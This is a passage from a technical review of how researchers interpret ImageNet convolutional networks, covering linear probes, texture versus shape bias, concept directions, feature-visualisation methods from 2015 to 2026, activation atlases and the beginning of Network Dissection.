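The original upper layers reached a top-1 accuracy of 62.5% from exactly the same activations, so weights that achieve this accuracy exist. The controls matched it after cuts at layers 1 and 2 but did worse after cuts at layers 3 to 6, especially 4 and 5. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. A newly trained classifier's poor performance on a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

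Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. Transferring layer 3 as well lowered accuracy slightly, and transferring layers 4 to 7 lowered it further. Most of the drop came from lost co-adaptation at layers 3 to 5 and from specialisation at layers 6 and 7. With all seven layers transferred, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower.

How specialised a layer appears also depends on the second task. The random halves were similar, since each contained on average six or seven of ImageNet's 13 cat species and breeds. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put 551 man-made classes in one half and 449 natural ones in the other, the loss at the last cut rose to 25 points. Each network took 9.5 days to train, so each figure is based on only a few runs.

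Training the copied layers further removed the loss in accuracy. Networks that began with layers from A beat those trained only on B by 1.6 points on average over all cuts. Frozen random layers did far worse than transferred ones. Accuracy was near chance with three or more random layers, but with three, the upper layers had failed to converge in training, so this too may be poor evidence of what the random layers contain. Model stitching later used a similar cut to compare networks.

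### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, avoided the problem of relearning by using linear probes. Let $h_k$ be the activations of layer $k$ for an image. The probe predicts the probabilities of the classes as

$$f_k(h_k)=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$$

where softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, finding the best $W$ and $b$ is a convex problem, which means that it has no local minima in which the probe could get stuck.

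A probe measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's outputs can predict the class, not how much information about the class the layer holds. A layer can't hold more of that information than the layer below it, because it computes everything from that layer (this is the data processing inequality). Probes still improve with depth because later layers arrange the information in a form that a weighted sum can use. The table gives the error of probes on ResNet-50 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

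| Part of ResNet-50 | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| conv2_x | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| conv3_x | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| conv4_x | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| conv5_x | 41%, 39%, 31% |

Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over its positions, so the probes had 256 inputs in conv2_x and 2,048 in conv5_x. The extra inputs could explain some of the improvement, but not the fall in error from 77% to 51% within conv4_x, where every block has 1,024 channels. In Inception v3, they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations and again found steady improvement with depth. Training requires only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the gradual change in the middle layers is a by-product.

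Probes can also reveal problems that don't show up in the final error. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for classifying handwritten digits, with a connection that bypassed the first half of the layers. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed layers did nothing useful.

Probes can score well even on an untrained network. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights, and most of the gain came from the first ReLU. A trained layer's score therefore needs to be compared with the same layer's score before training.

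In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made this comparison for AlexNet and ResNet-50 using artificial images in which they controlled shape, texture and colour independently. In one set, each image showed a large letter (the "shape") made up of small letters (the "texture"). A linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%.

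Training the networks to classify one property made that property easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at its maximum. The other properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. A property that a probe finds in a trained network may therefore be left over from the random starting weights. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, as did the untrained networks.

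### Texture against shape

The shapes and textures of real objects usually go together, so a network can succeed on ImageNet with either. The pictures by Zeiler and Fergus, with their dog faces and whole objects in the later layers, suggested that the networks build up shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which the two cues disagree. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 such images from 16 categories, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks in the test had correctly classified the original objects and textures. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match one of the two cues:

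$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

The measure was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for InceptionV1, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. It leaves out images for which neither answer was right, and there were many of those for both people and networks.

Classifying ImageNet images does not require much information about shape. Geirhos and colleagues report a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% for a modified ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are only 9 pixels wide, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version. They then restyled every ImageNet image to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn shape.

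Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced part of the texture bias to random cropping, a routine step in training that often cuts off parts of an object's outline. Training on central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training together brought it to 62.2%, but top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

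These figures are for particular networks and training recipes. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 28.2% for AlexNet with random crops, whereas Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9%. Among 16 accurate ImageNet models, those with higher accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias, so the numbers for AlexNet or ResNet-50 are a poor guide to current models. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) tries to increase shape bias in convolutional networks by changing the pooling layers.

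### Shape information that the classifier hardly uses

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode shape in its layers. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen layers of their centre-crop networks to classify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is 6.25%.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Images the classifier labelled by shape | 19.3% | 16.3% |
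| Images the classifier labelled by texture | 32.1% | 41.1% |
| Probe accuracy for shape, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe accuracy for texture, last convolutional layer | 65.6% | 80.9% |

A probe can decode shape from AlexNet more accurately than texture, yet AlexNet itself classifies by texture more often than by shape. The probe was trained with shape labels on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, and where the two cues agreed, this training did little to favour shape. Probe accuracy for shape fell across AlexNet's fully connected layers, and also after ResNet-50 averaged its final features over positions. Hermann and colleagues infer that the last layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, averaging also leaves the probe with 49 times fewer inputs, which may explain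 part of the drop.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked for shape information at every stage of ResNet-50. They made pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes. If a unit encodes shape, its activations should correlate across the same-shape pairs. They summed the correlations over all units and passed the totals through a softmax to estimate shares for shape, texture and everything else.

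They also trained a single convolutional layer on each frozen stage to mark which pixels belong to an object, and another to predict each pixel's class. They scored both by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover.

| Stage | Shape share | Texture share | Object outline | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
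| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6% | 50.9% |

Outlines can be read out at earlier stages than classes. From stage 4 to stage 5, the outline score stays level while the class score rises by 17 points. The shares are harder to interpret. A softmax never returns zero, so a share of 12.5% at stage 1 does not necessarily mean that an eighth of the units encode shape.

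Islam and colleagues were surprised by how much outline information the early stages contain, but the untrained baseline weakens this result. The last stage of a ResNet-50 with random weights scored 48.0% for outlines and 6.1% for classes, close to the scores of stages 1 and 2 in the trained network. An untrained baseline from stages 1 and 2 would be a fairer comparison. Reading the outlines with a three-layer probe instead of a one-layer one raised the random network's score to 58.0%, so a more powerful probe does some of the recognition itself.

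The outlines may also depend on texture. When Islam and colleagues tested the ImageNet-trained network on repainted photographs, it scored only 45.7% for outlines and 8.5% for classes. A network trained on repainted images reached 60.3% and 26.4%. The probes had been trained on ordinary photographs, where fur or feathers can show which pixels belong to an animal. The unfamiliar look of the repainted images may also have lowered the scores.

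How well the layers represent texture is a separate matter from how much the classifier relies on it. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined five layers in each of 12 ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They described a texture by how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ is active at the same positions $m$:

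$$G_{ij}=\sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

where $F_{im}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $m$. They sorted 5,640 texture images into 47 clusters by the distances between these matrices, without using labels, and compared the clusters with 47 human categories such as "striped" and "woven". The agreement grew with depth and was highest in the last of the five layers for most networks, but it peaked at about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5. That is as much information as a perfect sorting into six or seven equally large groups would give.

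This can be consistent with the falling texture share that Islam and colleagues found in ResNet-50, because a layer can devote fewer of its dimensions to texture and still arrange textures more as people do. The clustering shows only what stands out in the arrangement, and a trained probe could probably separate the categories better. Networks that better predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition did not match the human texture categories more closely, although with 12 networks only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

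### Concept directions and correlated cues

Researchers can train a probe for any property they have labelled examples of. To find a direction for "horse", they train a linear probe to separate a layer's activations for images with and without horses. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are called a concept activation vector. Researchers assume that moving along this direction means more "horse", and they often take the probe's high accuracy on new images as evidence.

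Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, challenged that evidence with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the first block of conv5_x, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. For horses, for example, they then collected images without horses that the horse probe had labelled as horses, and trained a second probe to detect these false positives. They used no pictures of horses to train the second probe, then tested it on real horses. Across the 148 objects, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% by chance.

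The directions of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", which are often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object, such as its usual surroundings.

The experiment does not show how heavily the first probe relied on accidental cues, because that probe selected the examples for the second. The two probes would overlap somewhat even if the first had mostly learned what horses look like, since its mistakes would then include horse-like animals. Every probe also had only 100 training images, with many thousands of activations per image, and separated them perfectly, so it could easily have used accidental cues. Still, an accuracy of 81% does not establish that a direction stands for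 horses, because a probe trained without any horses came within seven points of it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend additional tests, such as whether the probe responds where the object is in the image. Probes that applied the same weights at every position generally did better on such tests.

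## Optimised images for every layer, 2015 to 2026

A probe for horses may respond partly to grass or fences, which often appear in the same photographs. Activation maximisation can help to show which of these features matter. The search starts from noise and adds only what raises the activation, so grass should appear only if it raises the activation itself. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as a main reason to optimise images instead of collecting them.

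Erhan and colleagues introduced the search in 2009, but on images as large as ImageNet photographs it mostly produced noise. From 2015 on, researchers made it usable for every layer of an ImageNet classifier by adding a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\,\big(a(x)-R(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation under study. Many methods replace the penalty with a rule about how the image may change, for the same purpose. Every such penalty or rule is also an assumption about what the unit responds to, and it can add things to the image or keep them out.

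### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

Without a penalty, the search fills the image with high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next. These patterns activate the unit strongly but don't resemble anything in a photograph. There are two proposed explanations, and both may be right.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, trace the noise in optimised images to the first layer of a network almost identical to AlexNet. On ImageNet photographs, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five with the highest averaged 5.4. For both groups to affect a conv2 unit equally, the weights from the high-frequency filters must be about 17 times larger. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so it changes fine detail in the image far more than coarse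 shapes. They call this explanation tentative.

Olah and colleagues point to strides and pooling as a source of checkerboard patterns in the gradient. InceptionV1's first layer has 7 × 7 filters that move two pixels at a time, so each pixel falls under three or four filter positions along each dimension, or 9, 12 or 16 in total. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over these positions, so its size tends to alternate between neighbouring pixels. Max-pooling adds to the effect because it passes the gradient back to only one position in each neighbourhood.

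### Blurring, clipping and DeepDream

Yosinski and colleagues alternated between a gradient step of size $\eta$ and an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more natural:

$$x\leftarrow r\Big(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\Big)$$

They tried four operations, in which a pixel value of zero stands for the average ImageNet colour at that position.

| Operation | What it does | What it assumes |
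|---|---|---|
| Decay | Shrinks all pixel values by a fixed fraction | Extreme values are rare in photographs |
| Blur | Smooths the image every few steps | Neighbouring pixels are similar |
| Clipping by size | Sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero | The unit needs only part of the image |
| Clipping by contribution | Sets the pixels with the least effect on the activation to zero | The unit needs only part of the image |

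To find a pixel's contribution without running the network once per pixel, they multiplied its value by the gradient and summed over the three colours. They then generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and kept four they found recognisable. Their favourite combination, which produced most of their published images, used blurring with a very slight decay and no clipping. They had no numerical measure of quality and chose the main figures by hand, although they published one image for every channel of all five convolutional layers.

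Optimised images can reveal features that are missing from the photographs that most activate a unit. The top nine photographs for one conv5 unit showed dog faces and no flowers, but flowers were partly visible in its optimised images. The unit also responded to flowers when Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at a flowery blanket.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, described the technique that became known as DeepDream. It starts from a photograph and amplifies a whole layer at once. The usual objective is the sum of the squared activations, and its gradient explains the effect:

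$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\;\frac12\sum_k a_k(x)^2=\sum_k a_k(x)\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x}$$

Each activation affects the image in proportion to its current size, so the search strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. A cloud that looks a little like a bird gradually becomes a detailed bird. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced animals and buildings. The objects also depended on the starting photograph and the training data, which were mostly pictures of animals. DeepDream roughly shows how complex a layer's features are, but it can't show which units are responsible.

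Mordvintsev and colleagues also generated images for single classes, and their images of dumbbells included muscular arms. The network had probably seen few dumbbells without an arm. Optimised images can therefore show an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, if the network has learned to use them.

### The 2017 procedure

Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues instead used small random transformations and a different way of representing the image.

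The transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step, so the search favours patterns that still activate the unit afterwards. A checkerboard of single pixels becomes its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so on average it adds very little to the unit's activation, while a dog's ear still looks like an ear after the same shift. This assumes that small changes in position, angle and size do not substantially change the unit's response.

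The new description treats the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, a Fourier basis, and the search adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. In photographs, the strength of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency $f$. If $z$ holds the adjustable numbers, $w\approx1/f$ holds these typical strengths and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves into pixels, then the image is

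$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $w$ scales both the gradient that reaches $z$ and the effect of $z$ on the image. With plain gradient ascent, a wave with ten times the frequency therefore grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that brings the steps for all entries of $z$ to a similar size, so one of the two factors largely disappears and the wave grows about ten times more slowly.

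The red, green and blue values in a photograph are also correlated, since a bright pixel is usually bright in all three. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance matrix of the colours in the training images and factorised it as $LL^{\top}$. The search adjusts three uncorrelated channels, and multiplying by $L$ converts them to red, green and blue.

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as the average activation of one channel over all positions.
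2. Fill $z$ with small random numbers for each of the three uncorrelated colour channels.
3. Multiply $z$ by $w$, apply the inverse Fourier transform, multiply the colours by $L$, and bring the values into the permitted range for pixels, for instance with a sigmoid function.
4. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side and shift it randomly by up to 16 pixels.
5. Rescale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05, and rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
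6. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
7. Run the network on the result, compute the target, and use backpropagation to find its gradient with respect to $z$.
8. Update $z$ with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 for 2,560 steps, then apply step 3 once more to get the finished image.

Olah and colleagues judged the results by eye and noted that a fair comparison with other methods is difficult because each method has its own settings. They were also unsure whether the Fourier basis only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not converged, and the final image depends partly on when the search stops.

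### Image generators as priors

A stronger remedy is to let a second network draw the picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, trained a generator $G$ to turn the 4,096 activations of fc6 in CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, back into photographs. As Vitalab's summary of the method (2018) explains, training rewards $G$ for matching the original photograph both in its pixels and in the features that another fixed network computes from it. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes $G$ towards realism. The search then looks for the best input to the generator:

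$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in\mathbb{R}^{4096}} a\big(G(y)\big),\qquad x^{*}=G(y^{*})$$

Nguyen and colleagues, again judging by eye, considered the results the most realistic to date. But the generator has learned what photographs look like, so it can fill in details that don't affect the unit's activation, just as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders coloured grass green without any colour information. According to a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), the images also have limited diversity and resemble the nine photographs that activate the unit most. The generator worked less well for networks with other architectures, which makes it harder to use for comparing networks.

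### Choosing the target

The same search can visualise anything from one activation to a whole layer. In the table, $a_c(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $a(i,j)$ is the vector of all channel activations at that position.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $a_c(i,j)$ | One copy of the pattern, inside the receptive field |
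| Channel | $\sum_{i,j}a_c(i,j)$ | The pattern repeated across the image |
| Direction $v$ | $v\cdot a(i,j)$, at one position or summed | What a mixture of units responds to |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{c,i,j}a_c(i,j)^2$ | Whatever the layer already finds in the starting image |
| Class | The class score before softmax | Objects of the class, often several |

When optimising images for a class, Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising the class's raw score, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, than by maximising its probability. They suggest that, besides the reason Simonyan and colleagues gave, softmax may simply make the optimisation harder.

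They found that random directions often gave interpretable images, though less often than single units did. This result falls roughly between those of Szegedy and colleagues, who saw no difference, and *Network Dissection*, which found a large one. However, they picked the random directions in their figures by hand and gave no counts. They also found that adding the direction of a "black and white" unit to that of a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic.

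A single optimised image can show only part of what a unit responds to, whatever the target. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) give the example of the class "grocery store", which covers both shopfronts and rows of vegetables. A single search tends to mix the two, so Nguyen and colleagues started separate searches from different kinds of photographs.

Olah and colleagues instead optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing. For image $p$, let $G_p$ be the matrix that records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions, the same description of texture that de Paolis and colleagues later used. Written out as vectors, these matrices give the diversity term

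$$C=-\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_p)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_q)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_p)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_q)\rVert}$$

which the search maximises along with the activation. For unit 143 of mixed4a, the ordinary image showed eyes and downward curves and suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and what they shared was the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, and one of the strongly activating ones showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. For unit 55 of mixed4e, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars.

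The diversity term can also introduce differences unrelated to the unit, such as the eyes that Olah and colleagues saw in some images. A feature that appears in only one of the diverse images is therefore weak evidence about the unit until photographs confirm it.

### From edges to objects in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues used the procedure to visualise InceptionV1 from its lowest layers to its highest, and their summary of those layers became the standard account of what an ImageNet classifier learns. Most of the examples in the table below come from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. The last column gives the theoretical width of the receptive field along the widest path.

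| Layer | Label | Examples | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges | Edges at various angles | 7 |
| mixed3a | Textures | Small local patterns | 59 |
| mixed4a | Patterns | Bookshelves, dog eyes, text | 171 |
| mixed4b, mixed4c | Parts | Billiard balls, trees, wheels, dogs on leads | 235, 299 |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | Objects | Dog snouts, snake heads, turtle shells, sombreros | 363, 427 |

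The first step is well supported because the weights of conv2d0 apply directly to pixels, but "edges" describes only part of the layer. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* classes about 44% of conv2d0's units as Gabor filters, short striped patches that detect edges, and about 42% as colour-contrast detectors. It also finds units in the next layer that detect edges while tolerating small shifts.

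The labels fit the later layers less well. Houses and palm trees appear in mixed4c, among the "parts", while snouts and cat fur appear among the "objects". Even mixed4e has units for the textures of bread and cauliflower. The appendix shows every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b but describes only about four per layer (mixed4c has 512), and nobody counted how many channels fit their layer's label. The sequence also leaves out the last two modules, mixed5a, whose images are harder to interpret, and mixed5b, whose images are mostly "nonsensical collages".

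The choice of optimisation target affects the labels too. Most of the images are optimised to maximise a whole channel, which repeats the unit's pattern across the picture. In mixed3a, each copy is at most 59 pixels wide, so the image for a unit that detects a small curve or corner will look like a texture, whether or not the unit needs repetition to activate. From mixed4c on, the appendix often recommends maximising the channel at a single position instead.

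The architecture also accounts for part of the sequence. No unit in mixed3a can respond to a whole dog that fills the photograph, because its receptive field covers only a small piece of the image, whereas the receptive field in mixed4c is wider than the 224-pixel input. Larger receptive fields allow larger features but do not guarantee meaningful ones, so the later units' responses to snouts and wheels must come from training.

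*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) found a similar progression in newer networks with the Fourier method. In MobileNet, a small convolutional classifier, the images for layers 1 to 3 showed edges and fine textures, those for layers 5 to 8 showed honeycombs, grids and spirals, and those for layers 9 to 12 showed fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. These images too were described by eye, so the result repeats the original observation without making it more precise.

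### Activation atlases

Pictures of single units don't show which units tend to be active together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, started from the combinations that occur in real photographs:

1. Run one million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and record the activation vector of one layer at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
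2. Arrange the vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make an optimised image for each average.

If $v$ is the average and $h$ the activation vector of the image being optimised, the search maximises

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}=(h\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}(h,v)$$

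The dot product $h\cdot v$ can be large if a few of the units in $v$ are extremely active, whereas the cosine is high only when the units are active in roughly the right proportions.

The atlas for mixed4c has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit, with gradual transitions such as from sand to sea. Carter and colleagues estimated how much a cell supports a class by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the class score. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support the class "sandbar", while a single cell in mixed5b shows them together. In mixed4d, windows, cranes and water all support "fireboat".

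Carter and colleagues then used the atlases to predict the network's behaviour. One cell seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink gums with the red stitching of a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. In a larger test with 1,000 training images, sets of ten patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two out of five images. This is better evidence than the pictures alone, because the prediction could have failed. However, Carter and colleagues had selected the comparisons, and they say that they find no such patches for many pairs of classes.

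The layout is less reliable than the individual cells. UMAP flattens hundreds of dimensions into two, so vectors that share a cell may differ, and their average may match no real activation. Carter and colleagues also tried standard clustering algorithms, which produce averages close to real activations, but preferred the grid partly because its images looked better. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, and comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks isn't useful.

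### Fixing the frequencies

The 2017 procedure slowed the growth of high frequencies, but on deeper networks this was no longer enough to prevent noise. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the procedure's images for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, an excess they had not seen with VGG.

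Their method, MACO, fixes the frequencies altogether. A wave has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO sets $r$ to the average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phase:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,a\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\Big),\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

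Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. Fel and colleagues justify the choice by experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from the phase.

Fel and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with three scores, computed on images of 500 ImageNet classes. For a ResNet, MACO beat the 2017 procedure on all of them:

- The distance to real photographs of the class, measured in the network's middle layers, fell from 1,837 to 1,248.
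- The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distribution of generated images with that of photographs, fell only from 318 to 313.
- VGG-16 recognised the intended class in 90% of the images, compared with 20%. Five other classifiers also did better.

All three scores apply to class outputs, so they don't establish that MACO gives better pictures of middle layers. In a test on another transformer, removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images less natural. MACO also fixes the magnitude of each frequency, so it cannot produce some images. For example, evenly spaced stripes across the whole picture concentrate nearly all their energy in a few frequencies, so MACO cannot draw them, even for a unit that responds only to them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may sometimes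 need an unnatural spectrum.

### Matching real activations

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximising the activation. Their search looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a class, these are random photographs of that class, and for a hidden unit they are the image patches that activate it most. Let $z_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th largest activation of a channel over its $P$ positions, and $\bar z'_{(k)}$ the average of the $k$-th largest values in the real images. For each channel, the search minimises

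$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\big(z_{(k)}-\bar z'_{(k)}\big)^2$$

If an eye detector is strongly active at only two positions in real images, an optimised image covered in eyes gets a large penalty. Because the values are sorted, the penalty doesn't depend on where the eyes are.

Without a further step, VITAL's images for hidden units would also copy the background. If the patches that activate a beak unit all contain grass, the image would include grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation. How well the image separates the beak from the grass depends on that estimate.

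The table gives their results for ResNet-50 class images. CLIP is a separate network that matches images with text. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's features.

| Method | ResNet-50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 procedure | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | 36 |
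| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

VITAL's high accuracy on ResNet-50 is expected, because the search copies the activations of photographs of the class. The FID here also uses ResNet-50's features, which gives VITAL and DeepInversion a similar advantage. The CLIP result is stronger evidence that the images are recognisable, since CLIP was not used to make them. But a picture built from photographs of a class can be recognisable without revealing much about how the network identifies that class. VITAL's use of photographs also brings back some of the problem that optimisation was meant to avoid, because photographs mix the features that cause an activation with others that only accompany them.

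These tests also cast some doubt on MACO's advantage. In the comparison by Görgün and colleagues, MACO had a worse FID than the 2017 procedure for three of the five networks.

### Penalties as hidden priors

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that hand-made penalties bias the picture by design. The image that maximises $a(x)-\lambda R(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, is also the most probable image under the distribution

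$$\pi(x)\propto \underbrace{e^{-\lambda R(x)}}_{\text{implied prior}}\;e^{a(x)}$$

The penalty thus builds in an assumption about which images are common. If it favours smooth images, the optimised image will be smooth even when the unit responds to rough textures, and a viewer can't tell which features come from the unit and which from the penalty.

Their other objection would apply even to a perfect penalty. In high dimensions, the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. If each pixel were drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on grey, the most probable image would be plain grey, but almost every sample would look like static. Similarly, an image that maximises a unit's activation may be very unlike the images that normally activate it.

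Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples instead of searching for a maximum. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, they sample from

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to $p$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the samples activate the feature. In practice, a diffusion model replaces $p$. It generates images by gradually removing noise, and the gradient of the activation shifts the image at each step.

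They tested this on DINOv3, a vision network trained without class labels. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation, so that no method could score better by activating the features less. Over 100 random features, their images scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO. On NRQM, another such measure, the scores were 6.8 and 4.5. Raters also found the meaning of their images clearer.

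Both automatic measures give higher scores to images that look good, and a diffusion model produces such images for any feature. Like the generator of 2016, the model can also add plausible details that are not needed to activate the feature. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses. They did not test an ImageNet classifier, so it is unknown how much of the sequence from edges to objects would look different with their method.

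## Naming units and tracing their connections, 2017 to 2021

People chose the labels "edges", "textures" and "objects" for the layers of InceptionV1 by looking at optimised images, and nobody counted how many units fit each label. In *Network Dissection*, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues ran networks on photographs in which people had outlined and named things. Instead of relying on a viewer's judgement, they scored each unit by how closely the regions where it was active matched the outlines.

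### Scoring a unit against labelled regions

The photographs come from Broden, a collection that merges five labelled datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours, and most of the labels apply to exact pixels. The procedure for unit $k$ is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map, its grid of activations for that image.
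2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image by interpolating between positions.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form the mask $M_k(x)$.
5. For each concept $c$, compare the mask with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ by intersection over union. The sums run over all images that have labels of the same type as $c$:

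$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

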